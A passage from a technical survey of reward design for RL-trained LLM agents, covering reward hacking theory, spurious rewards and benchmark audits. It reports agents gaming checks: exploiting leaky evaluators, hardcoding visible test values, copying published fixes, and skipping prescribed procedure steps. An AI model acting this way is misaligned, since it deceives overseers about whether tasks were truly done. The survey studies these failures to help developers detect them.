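Agreement between reward and task success rate at every checkpoint cannot show that the reward is safe to optimise indefinitely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this claim precise by comparing policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. It defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in that set in opposite order.

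One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth one point to the owner, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the two functions are unhackable, because no set with a higher reward is worse for the owner. They become hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen earns a reward of 1 and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and nothing otherwise earns a higher average reward, 1.2, but is worth only 1.2 to the owner. The random case applies to language models because they normally choose their words at random from a probability distribution.

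Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. (In their abstract, they say that one of the two must be constant, which leaves out pairs with identical rankings.) Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the reward doesn't avoid the problem. For any finite set of policies, however, there are unhackable pairs in which the rankings differ and neither reward is constant. The checkpoints of a training run are a finite set, so a reward can agree with the evaluation on all of them and still be hackable over the policies that further training could reach.

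By this definition, a per-field reward is hackable with respect to the TSR, since it can rise while the TSR falls to zero, as in the earlier example of six-field forms. But per-field rewards can still be useful, because training may never produce a change that raises the reward while lowering the TSR. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. The proof by Skalse and colleagues also covers only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

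*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the policy that training starts from. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. But controlled cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

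Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in all five environments they tested. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the true reward fell from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000 after training. In a language-model experiment similar to Gao and colleagues', it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in every environment, so a positive correlation before training isn't enough to rule out reward hacking. But at least three of the environments were already known examples of hacking, so the results don't show how often correlated rewards fail.

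They also prove a lower limit on the true gain from training. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where r is the correlation and χ² measures how much the states and actions that the new policy visits differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.17. If χ² is 4, the limit is about −1.2, so the true reward may have fallen. The same increase in reward is thus better evidence of progress if the agent has changed little.

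Laidlaw and colleagues' definition leaves out some failures that matter to developers. A run whose TSR doubles and then loses half of that gain is over-optimised in Gao and colleagues' sense, but it isn't hacking under this definition because the agent is still better than at the start. A flat TSR doesn't count as hacking either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

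A developer can't use either theory to predict whether a particular reward will fail in a particular run. Both assume that the true reward is known, but a developer has only an evaluation, which may also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that harmful changes exist, but not how likely training is to make them. The correlation r can be estimated from the untrained agent's rollouts, but that estimate doesn't show how the reward scores outputs the agent hasn't produced yet.

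### Rising scores without the intended behaviour

Reward and evaluation scores can both rise because the agent has improved at the task, even if it has not learned the behavior the developer intended. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents that have to ask questions before answering. In one task, MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a case, questions a simulated patient and chooses among several answers to a medical question. The outcome-based reward rose during training, but the number of new clinical facts the agent obtained per question did not, and at times it fell.

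Zou and colleagues then replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown". The untrained agent's score dropped from 41.25 to 30.50, while the trained agent's dropped only from 61.00 to 55.50. Training raised the score by 19.75 points with real answers and by 25 points with "Unknown" answers. The agent seems to have become much better at guessing from the initial description, and its gain doesn't depend on getting more information from the patient.

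A TSR based on the final answer would have correctly risen along with the reward, because the agent did get more cases right. The problem would appear in use if the initial descriptions were less informative than those in the benchmark. Developers can easily test for this in any agent that is supposed to look things up by replacing the tool results with empty ones.

The problem lay partly in the reward and partly in the agent, which used the answers so poorly that asking good questions barely raised its reward. When Zou and colleagues kept the questions fixed but had a stronger model or a written rule interpret the answers, informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward. Amazon's coding agent, by contrast, learned to ask questions without writing better code.

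Rewards that a model generates for itself, such as credit for matching its own most common answer, can fail more abruptly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* cites work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025) in which prolonged training on such rewards led to reward hacking and a collapse in performance. A short trial run could easily end before such a collapse. The reward curve wouldn't reveal it either, because a model that always agrees with itself gets the same reward as one that is always correct.

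### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

Coding tasks make it fairly easy to keep an evaluation separate from the reward. Developers can train the agent on one set of tests, or with one program for running them, and use another to audit the results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design. It trains four models for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems and holds out another 163. The reward combines the result from a deliberately leaky evaluator with a small reward for format. A strict evaluator scores the same programs on the same test cases but does not affect training. The difference between the two pass rates therefore comes entirely from the leaky evaluator's leniency, and tracking it shows when a model starts to exploit the leak.

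*SpecBench* (2026) measures a similar gap in finished agents that can see some of the tests for a large programming project. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, and only the hidden tests distinguished them. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Once an agent passes almost every visible test, the visible score can't show further changes in quality. In a training run, the reward would stay flat while TSR could be rising or falling.

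*Countdown-Code* (2026) emphasises that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may contain an honest mistake that the visible tests don't cover. The study shows the model at most three tests per problem, and counts a program as a hack only if a monitor finds values copied from the visible tests or a fixed return value designed to pass them. It divides the number of hacks by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all programs would give a model that fails every test a hack rate of zero, which would make it look honest.

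The choice of denominator also matters when comparing checkpoints. Suppose an untrained model passes the visible tests on 10% of its attempts, and one in five of those passing programs is a hack. After training, it passes on 80%, and one in five is still a hack. Hacks have grown from 2% to 16% of all attempts, but a passing program is no more likely to be one. In Zhang's experiment with short programming tasks, the share of wrongly accepted programs likewise didn't grow over 400 steps.

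Hidden tests miss some exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language models, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead copied the published fix from the internet. Because the copied fix is correct, it passes hidden tests as well as visible ones. A developer has to inspect the agent's actions to catch the copying, or cut off access to the solution to prevent it. When Xiaomi's team tried to provoke such behaviour, it found many routes to the solution that it hadn't observed during training and that its existing safeguards didn't cover.

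### Why a correlation across checkpoints is weak evidence

The correlation between a run's reward and its TSR is usually high but means very little, because two series that both rise over time correlate whatever the reason for each rise. The following invented run is an example.

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
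| TSR | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The correlation between reward and TSR is 0.98, slightly lower than the 0.99 correlation between step number and TSR. Anything else that grew steadily during the run, such as answer length, would also correlate strongly with TSR.

Comparing the changes between consecutive checkpoints removes the trend. The reward rose by 0.12, 0.08, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.12, and the TSR by 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.02. The correlation between these changes is −0.99, since the TSR improved most when the reward improved least. On a test of 150 tasks, changes of 2 to 7 points could be mostly noise, so this doesn't prove that the reward is bad. With AWS's default of an evaluation every 10 steps for 50 steps, a single run has too few points to show whether it is.

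It is more informative when the reward and the TSR change direction together than when both only rise. If both climb, drop after a faulty update and recover at the same checkpoints, a common trend is a poor explanation for the match. The developer still has to check the completion rate, because a sudden loss of readable answers would lower both scores under almost any reward.

Comparing separate runs at the same step also removes the trend. A developer could train five agents with the same reward and different random seeds, then check whether the runs with higher held-out reward at step 50 also have higher TSR. With only five runs, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a significant correlation could arise because some runs learned the output format sooner, which would raise both scores.

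## Experiments that change the reward and keep the evaluation fixed

To test whether another reward would work better, developers can train several copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and amount of computation, but give each copy a different reward and score them all with one evaluation. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the reward caused the difference. This experiment gives the strongest evidence about reward design because it directly tests the effect of training on each reward.

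A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training itself. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for repairing failed tool calls. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 11.00% to 14.88% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of whether models call the right tools with the right arguments. But they varied only the training algorithm and kept the reward the same. On their own test of repairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed 0.7% of failed calls on the first try before training and 4.7% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, reached 3.2%.

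*TIER* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 1,240 examples with different rewards and tested them on BFCL. The untrained model scored 64.31%, and the model trained on the proposed reward scored 68.92%, a gain of 4.6 points. A simple reward gained 2.0 points, so the new design accounts for the other 2.6.

Researchers can also remove the tool that the agent is supposed to learn to use. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. One version had no tool during training, one had the tool and a reward for correct answers, and one also got a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. When trained without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL ended up with almost no gains or losses from tool calls, so the effects in the other versions didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The bonus led to many more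 calls, including harmful ones on questions the model could already answer.

Any experiment of this kind can be biased toward a reward that closely resembles the evaluation, because training on a measure tends to raise that measure. The result is more informative when the less similar reward leads to the higher score.

### Research agents trained on word overlap or a judge

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) compares two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching and reading the web. One was the F1 score for word overlap, which combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The other was a right-or-wrong verdict from a small language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded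 every agent on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Over three runs per reward, the agents trained on Flash-Lite's verdicts scored much higher than those trained on F1.

Word overlap can score wrong answers too high and correct answers too low. If a composer was born on "2 June 1943", the wrong answer "June 3, 1943" shares two of three words with the reference and scores 0.67. In a group of attempts at this question, GRPO would favour that wrong date over no answer. The correct answer "56,000" scores 0 against the reference "56000". The published definition removes punctuation, which should make these match, so the code apparently does something else.

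The judge's verdicts nearly matched the evaluation's. The two Gemini models agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, and when Wan and colleagues examined the other 28, they found the small model wrong in 15 and the stronger one wrong in 13. The experiment's design therefore favoured the reward that won. The result still matters if the evaluation is sound, and it probably is, because every question has a short reference answer and a manual check of 100 verdicts found strong agreement. The agents also did about as well when GPT-5-Nano, an OpenAI model, supplied the reward, so they probably didn't just learn to produce answers that Gemini models accept.

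But word overlap also gives partial credit and the judge doesn't, so the experiment can't show whether the group trained with the judge did better because the judge was more accurate or because it gave no partial credit. A third group trained on exact match would help separate these explanations, because exact match also gives no partial credit but rejects many correct answers.

The overall improvement from 61.4% to 71.1% combines the effects of the reward, a different training algorithm, harder and cleaner training questions, and a rule that lets the agent continue after an error during testing. That rule alone raised the score from 69.9% to 71.1% without further training.

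Wan and colleagues also added a small reward for giving any answer, even a wrong one, and found almost no effect. The judge's reward already required an answer that the program could read, so the agent could already learn the format from it. Better formatting may therefore still have contributed to the gains.

### Outcome and process rewards for search agents

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also gives credit to individual steps. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared one outcome reward with three process methods on agents that search a copy of Wikipedia. They trained each agent on 9,000 questions and tested it on 4,125, with four attempts per question.

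The outcome reward was exact match. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations. Tree-GRPO splits an attempt into branches partway through and compares how they end. IGPO rewards each search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. "Hermes" and "XML" are tool-call formats.

| Base model and format | Outcome | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
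|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |
| Mean of the five | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that the outcome reward came first in three of the five settings, but on average it tied with GiGPO. They report one score per setting and no spread across training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

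The outcome reward was also identical to the evaluation. This probably gave it little advantage over GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, which start from the same outcomes and only divide the credit differently. IGPO adds something that the evaluation doesn't measure, and its results varied most. On Qwen3-8B with the Hermes format, it nearly matched the outcome reward. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it scored 16 points lower than the outcome reward, and the agent searched only once per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to show whether a search had helped.

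The tool-call format affected Qwen3-8B's score more than the choice of reward did. With the outcome reward, switching from Hermes to XML lowered the score by 7.1 points, while the best and worst rewards differed by 4.9 points with Hermes and 3.0 with XML. A study that used a different format for each reward could easily attribute a difference caused by the format to the reward.

A faulty condition can affect the ranking of rewards even when it is the same for all of them. The usual copy of Wikipedia lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agent trained on the outcome reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably by guessing or from memory. For 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced successes that didn't come from finding the evidence. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2–6 points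 lower than those trained on a repaired one, and the outcome reward dropped from first place to third. When Zhao and colleagues removed the affected questions, the two copies gave nearly equal results.

Better answers also didn't require better searches. From the same point in a search, the agent trained on the outcome reward found 37.2% of the supporting documents with its next query, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model. GiGPO raised this share from 40.0% to 49.6%, but its agent gave fewer correct final answers. Ranking these rewards by search quality would therefore give a different order than ranking them by correct answers.

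### Coarse and fine rewards for tool calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four small models on 4,000 tool-calling examples. Their reward gives 1 for the right format and between −3 and 3 for correctness:

correctness = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3.

The reward gives 1 point for matching tool names, 1 point per call for matching parameter names, and 1 point for each correct parameter value. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, started at 19.41% on BFCL and reached 46.20% with this reward, compared with 40.71% with a coarser version. BFCL accepts a call only if the tool and all its arguments are acceptable, so the coarser reward resembled the evaluation more. The finer reward still scored higher, which is more convincing than a higher score from a reward that nearly copied the evaluation.

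*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* found the opposite with a reward of 1 if the format and the entire call were correct and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward beat training with partial credit on BFCL, mainly on the questions and tools contributed by users, where the model reached 80.38%. The researchers suspect that their model exploited the partial credit. The better reward in this study was the one closer to the evaluation. However, the two studies also differed in model size and training data. The NVIDIA team mostly trained models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and drew on about 70,000 examples, so their models probably produced more of the complete successes that a binary reward depends on.

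Liu (2026) tested a compromise in *ToolRLA*, using a Qwen3-14B assistant for financial advisers. The correctness reward multiplies three scores: whether the tool names exist, the share of required tools the agent called, and the accuracy of the parameters. A zero on any score makes the correctness reward zero, whereas a sum would still give credit for the other two.

Suppose an agent has to book a train with a call that gives a destination and a date. The table shows how three kinds of reward would score the call from 0 to 1. The first is the share of points the call earns under the formula from *ToolRL*. For the product, we assume that one wrong value out of two halves the accuracy.

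| Tool call | Sum | Product | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right tool, wrong date | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cancels a train instead, same destination and date | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

By the published formula, the sum scores cancelling the train no lower than booking it for the wrong day. The product scores cancelling lower and still gives partial credit for the less serious error of booking the wrong day.

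On Liu's benchmark of 500 queries, the product led to a task completion rate of 88%, compared with 80% for the sum and 82% for a binary reward. The 8-point difference between the product and the sum is larger than sampling error on 500 queries would normally produce. The 7-point improvement reported in the abstract is in the rate of tool errors, which was 15% with the product and 22% with the sum. The binary reward most resembles the completion rate but led to fewer completed tasks than the product, so resemblance to the evaluation doesn't explain the result.

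The result is best treated as provisional because *ToolRLA* is a single-author preprint with a private benchmark, and Liu reports neither repeated training runs nor the formula for the sum. If the sum ranged from 0 to 3 and the product from 0 to 1, switching between them also changed the weight of correctness relative to the rewards for format and efficiency. Liu also classifies 200 failures, but an agent that completed 91% of the 500 queries should have failed only 45. Repeated attempts could explain the difference, but Liu doesn't mention any.

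A reward that works in one experiment can fail badly in another. In *TIER*'s comparison, training with Qian and colleagues' reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 64.31% to 37.27%. The model still chose and filled in 84.10% of ordinary single calls correctly, but when no tool was relevant, it correctly refrained from calling one only 0.81% of the time, down from 79.08%. In the original study, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same reward scored 84.85% on such cases. Its training data included examples where the model should answer without a tool, which *TIER*'s experiment may have lacked. The comparison also tested *TIER*'s own competing reward.

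In *ToolRL*, adding a bonus for longer reasoning to the reward was a clear failure. The models' reasoning generally got longer and earned more of the bonus, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 33.23% on BFCL, down from 46.20% with the original reward, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 48.89%, down from 52.98%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 0.9 points. Without the original reward for comparison, the 1.5B model's result would have looked like a success, because 33.23% is still far above its untrained score of 19.41%.

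Qian and colleagues also show why the training reward can't replace the evaluation in these comparisons. They trained one copy of the 3B model from its original state and another after supervised fine-tuning on 400 examples. The second copy earned more reward in training but scored lower on BFCL (46.42% versus 52.98%).

### When partial credit raises full success

How each reward treats a near miss helps explain the conflicting results. Suppose four attempts at a six-field form get six, five, three and two fields right. Under a per-field reward, GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Under exact match, the fully correct attempt gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. The attempt with five correct fields therefore becomes more likely under the per-field reward and less likely under exact match.

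Reinforcing near misses helps if they are a step towards success. An agent that learns to get five fields right will more often get all six right by chance, and training can then reinforce those successes. This is most useful for a model that almost never completes a task, like the smallest model in *ToolRL*.

Partial credit can fail to raise TSR when an agent gets a near miss by skipping a step that success requires. Suppose an agent can skip a difficult inspection and always get five of six fields right. If it attempts the inspection, it gets all six right 20% of the time, but otherwise runs out of turns and gets only two right. Under a per-field reward, attempting the inspection earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2/6, or about 0.47, while skipping it earns about 0.83. This reward trains the agent to skip, which leaves it with a TSR of zero. An exact-match reward gives an average of 0.2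 for attempting and zero for skipping, so it trains the agent to attempt the inspection. With these numbers, the per-field reward favours attempting the inspection only once the agent succeeds at it more than 75% of the time.

GRPO rescales reward differences within each group, so a small reward for the last field is not a problem in itself. But if the reward also includes bonuses for speed or length, those can vary by more than the sixth of a point given for the last field. If no attempt gets the last field right, the model can't learn it from either reward.

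Developers can change the reward during a training run. *MATCH* describes Tool-Zero, a method that changes how strict its partial credit is from one training stage to the next. A developer could use partial credit until most groups contain at least one complete success and then switch to exact match. If the TSR was flat before the switch and rises after it, partial credit was probably limiting the agent.

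### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewards that, unlike those in the comparisons above, make no sense. They used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on maths problems and measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
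| Answers matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Training with a correct reward raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with a random reward raised it by 21.4, almost three-quarters as much. With only a before-and-after comparison, the full 29.1 points would have seemed to come from rewarding correct answers, but the correct reward gained only 7.7 points more than the random one. Rewards like the random one often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

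The researchers' explanation starts from the Qwen model's frequent use of Python code in its reasoning. The model can't run the code, but its answers are more accurate when they include it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. Prompting the model to use Python also raised its score without any training.

A random reward favours no answer on average, so it is less obvious why it would strengthen this habit. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.90, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability and so never restricts an increase. Clipping therefore restrains increases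 in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, and the model drifts towards what it already does often. When the researchers turned clipping off, the random reward no longer produced a reliable gain. The drift helps only if what the model already does often tends to produce correct answers, which could explain why other model families didn't benefit.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark published after its release. They then trained it on new computer-generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its performance, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

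Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that several studies, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported scores that were too low for their untrained models, partly because the prompts and answer formats didn't suit those models. If so, some of the gain came from the model learning to present answers it could already find. The 13.8-point gain from the format reward is consistent with this.

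These explanations are compatible, because in each, training brings out something the model could already do. The role of clipping is less certain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs less varied, but that reducing variety isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also argue that random rewards can help models that haven't seen the test.

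There is much less evidence for agents. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by querying a database of linked facts. With a random reward, the agent ended with 5.04% exact matches, against 19.91% and 31.49% with two other rewards the researchers had tried and set aside. Random rewards evidently don't raise every score, but this was a single run intended as a quick check. An agent that has to fetch facts it doesn't know may have less hidden ability for training to bring out. But the search agents that answered questions without the supporting documents suggest that the problem can still arise.

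Even a large rise in TSR after training is therefore not enough to credit the reward, since a reward with no information in it produced a gain of 21 points. Developers also need to know how much the same model would have gained from a reward that ignores whether the task was done correctly.

### A three-arm experiment

A developer can test a proposed reward by training the same base model separately on that reward, on plain exact match, and on a control reward that ignores correctness. Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. The base model without this training should take the same test, with the final versions of the prompt and the form.

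A format-only control rewards any readable answer and shows how much of the gain comes from readability. Once every attempt is readable, this reward provides no further training signal, so this arm may level off early. A random-reward control shows the effect of the training procedure alone. For a dense reward, the developer can create this control by shuffling the proposed rewards among the attempts at each task. This keeps the spread of rewards in every group but breaks their connection to the answers. If there is money for only one control, format-only is the better choice for form-filling agents because missing tags and unreadable forms are a common cause of failure.

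Everything else has to be the same in all three arms, including the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint can determine the result. In some longer runs by Zhao and colleagues, agents scored best in the first half of training and then got worse, so evaluating every run at its last step would penalise rewards that help agents learn quickly. Choosing each run's checkpoint on validation tasks avoids this.

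The table shows how to interpret the results. "Equal" means the difference is within the margin of error, which would be about 6 points with five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 4 points across runs.

| TSR after training | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Proposed > exact match > control | The proposed reward adds something, and it won on a measure that favours exact match |
| Proposed = exact match > control | Rewarding correctness matters, but the extra design has no measurable benefit |
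| Exact match > proposed > control | The proposed reward teaches the task, but partial credit or an added bonus holds the agent back |
| Proposed > exact match = control | Complete successes were probably too rare for exact match to teach much, so partial credit was needed |
| All equal, and above the untrained model | The gain doesn't depend on rewarding correctness and is no evidence for the proposed reward |
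| Control > proposed | The proposed reward does harm, through an exploit, a bug or a conflict with the TSR |
| All equal to the untrained model | The training was too short, the rewards rarely varied within groups, or the test was too small |

If the proposed reward and the control produce the same task success rate, the developer should also compare success among readable answers. The agent trained with the control might return more readable forms, while the agent trained with the proposed reward fills them in more accurately. In that case the proposed reward did teach something about the task, and adding a format requirement might combine both gains.

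Like double scoring, comparing the three arms can't reveal errors in an answer key that the rewards and the evaluation share. The result also applies only to the base model in the experiment, so a developer who switches to another model should at least run the control again.

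## Audits of the external evaluation

The external evaluation can also be faulty, although the checks described so far treat it as the standard. Since 2025, researchers have audited several agent benchmarks, including SOP-Bench, and found wrong answer keys, tests that reject correct work, and tasks that an agent can pass without doing them.

### Correct answers without the procedure

Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 of SOP-Bench's domains with four open-weight models and recorded which tools each agent called. They define coverage as |C ∩ N| / |N|, where N is the set of tools the task was expected to need and C is the set the agent called. Their "grounded" success rate counts a correct answer only if coverage is at least 0.5. The ordinary TSR is the grounded rate plus the share of tasks that the agent got right with lower coverage.

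The two rates differ most in the "know your business" domain, where the agent should run several checks on a company before deciding on it. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 got 73 of 90 cases right, a TSR of 81%. In 36 of those 73 cases it had called fewer than half of the expected tools, so its grounded rate was 41%. The same criterion defines the 31–49% of correct answers described earlier as bypassing the prescribed checks. An agent that called 40% of the expected tools also counts as ungrounded, so the measure doesn't support the statement in the paper's introduction that these agents hadn't run a single prescribed tool.

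When a server released the procedure one step at a time, DeepSeek stopped taking shortcuts and its TSR fell to 39%, with every success grounded. Training an agent to follow the procedure faithfully could have the same effect, and a developer who looked only at the TSR would conclude that the reward was bad. The TSR can also overstate an improvement. Rewriting the procedures raised DeepSeek's TSR by 21.8 points across 12 domains but its grounded rate by only 17.8, because the clearer text also made it easier to infer answers without the tools.

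The threshold of one half is a compromise, since some procedures branch and a correct run may skip many tools. Moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 hardly changed the results, but requiring every expected tool reversed the finding for GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, which then followed the procedure less often with step-by-step delivery than without it. The measure also checks only the names of the tools, so an agent passes even if it calls them in the wrong order or ignores what they return. For two branching procedures, Schabert and Peters had to infer the expected tools from what most correct runs had called, so the standard there depends partly on the agents being tested.

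Their TSR is also measured slightly differently from the TSR in the original SOP-Bench results. Their looser matching could accept "not approved" when the correct answer is "approved", and they spot-checked it but didn't validate it at scale. They argue that their set-up is comparable to the original because their baseline of 61% falls within the original benchmark's range of best results per domain, 57% to 100%. But an average within such a wide range can't show that the two scorers would mark the same output alike. A developer who wants to compare TSRs from two sources needs to run both scorers on the same outputs.

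### A tool that contradicts the answer key

Schabert and Peters left out one domain, warehouse package inspection, because of a bug. One of its tools should report whether a package's barcode matches the order, but it reports a match whenever the order number is even, while the answer key uses separately generated values. The two differ in 62 of the 150 cases (41%), so Schabert and Peters calculate that an agent that follows the procedure perfectly can score at most 58.7%.

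DeepSeek scored 45% when it received the procedure step by step, and the records show that it carried out the steps correctly. It scored 57% with the whole procedure in its prompt, because it read the barcode result from a column in the input data instead of relying on the tool. An agent trained on these tasks with a reward based on the same key would get a higher reward by ignoring the tool, and its TSR would rise along with the reward as it learned to do so.

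### Four faults and their effects

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on a review of 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that a positive score indicates success. The barcode bug violates task validity, and a matching rule that accepts "not approved" for "approved" violates outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of results in all ten.

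A developer who uses a benchmark to check a reward also needs to know which way a fault pushes the comparison.

| Fault in the evaluation | Effect on the comparison with the reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers that the reward shares | False agreement: both scores rise as the agent learns the errors |
| Marking that rejects correct work | False disagreement: the reward rises and the TSR doesn't, although the agent has improved |
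| A way to pass that the benchmark didn't intend | The TSR rises without the intended ability |
| Test tasks that the model saw in training | The TSR is too high, and may rise further as the model draws on what it remembers |

### Wrong reference answers

Suppose a test has 100 aircraft forms, and the answer key is consistently wrong on 20 of them. For example, every aircraft with a certain fault might be marked as cleared in the key when the procedure requires grounding it. The training tasks have the same error, and the reward uses the same key.

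| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 80 forms with a correct key: agent is right | 56 | 60 |
| 20 forms with a wrong key: agent is right | 14 | 1 |
| 20 forms with a wrong key: agent copies the error | 3 | 18 |
| TSR according to the key | 59% | 78% |
| Actual success | 70% | 61% |

The TSR rises by 19 points while actual success falls by 9, and double scoring would find no disagreement.

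Random mistakes in the answer keys are less harmful, because the agent can't learn a rule that predicts them. If 20% of the keys contain random typing errors, a true rise from 50% to 70% will show up as a rise from about 40% to 56%. The measured gain is smaller than the true gain but has the right sign.

Some of the errors auditors have found follow a pattern. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The benchmark's airline agent must follow a written policy that allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. In one task the customer wants to do neither, but the answer key has the agent send a $150 certificate. An agent trained on such keys could learn to give compensation that the policy forbids, and it would receive full marks for doing so. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors and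 inconsistencies limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

After the answer keys were corrected and the customers' instructions clarified, GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, and that of the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. The clearer instructions contributed to the gains along with the corrected keys, since 31 of the 50 airline instructions had been ambiguous. In the retail tasks, 53 of the 115 instructions had also been ambiguous. For example, a customer might be told to pay with "the credit card" despite having more than one on file. The same faults persisted in τ²-bench at the time, so they may have affected the results of Oh and colleagues, who tested ways of choosing between attempts on its airline tasks.

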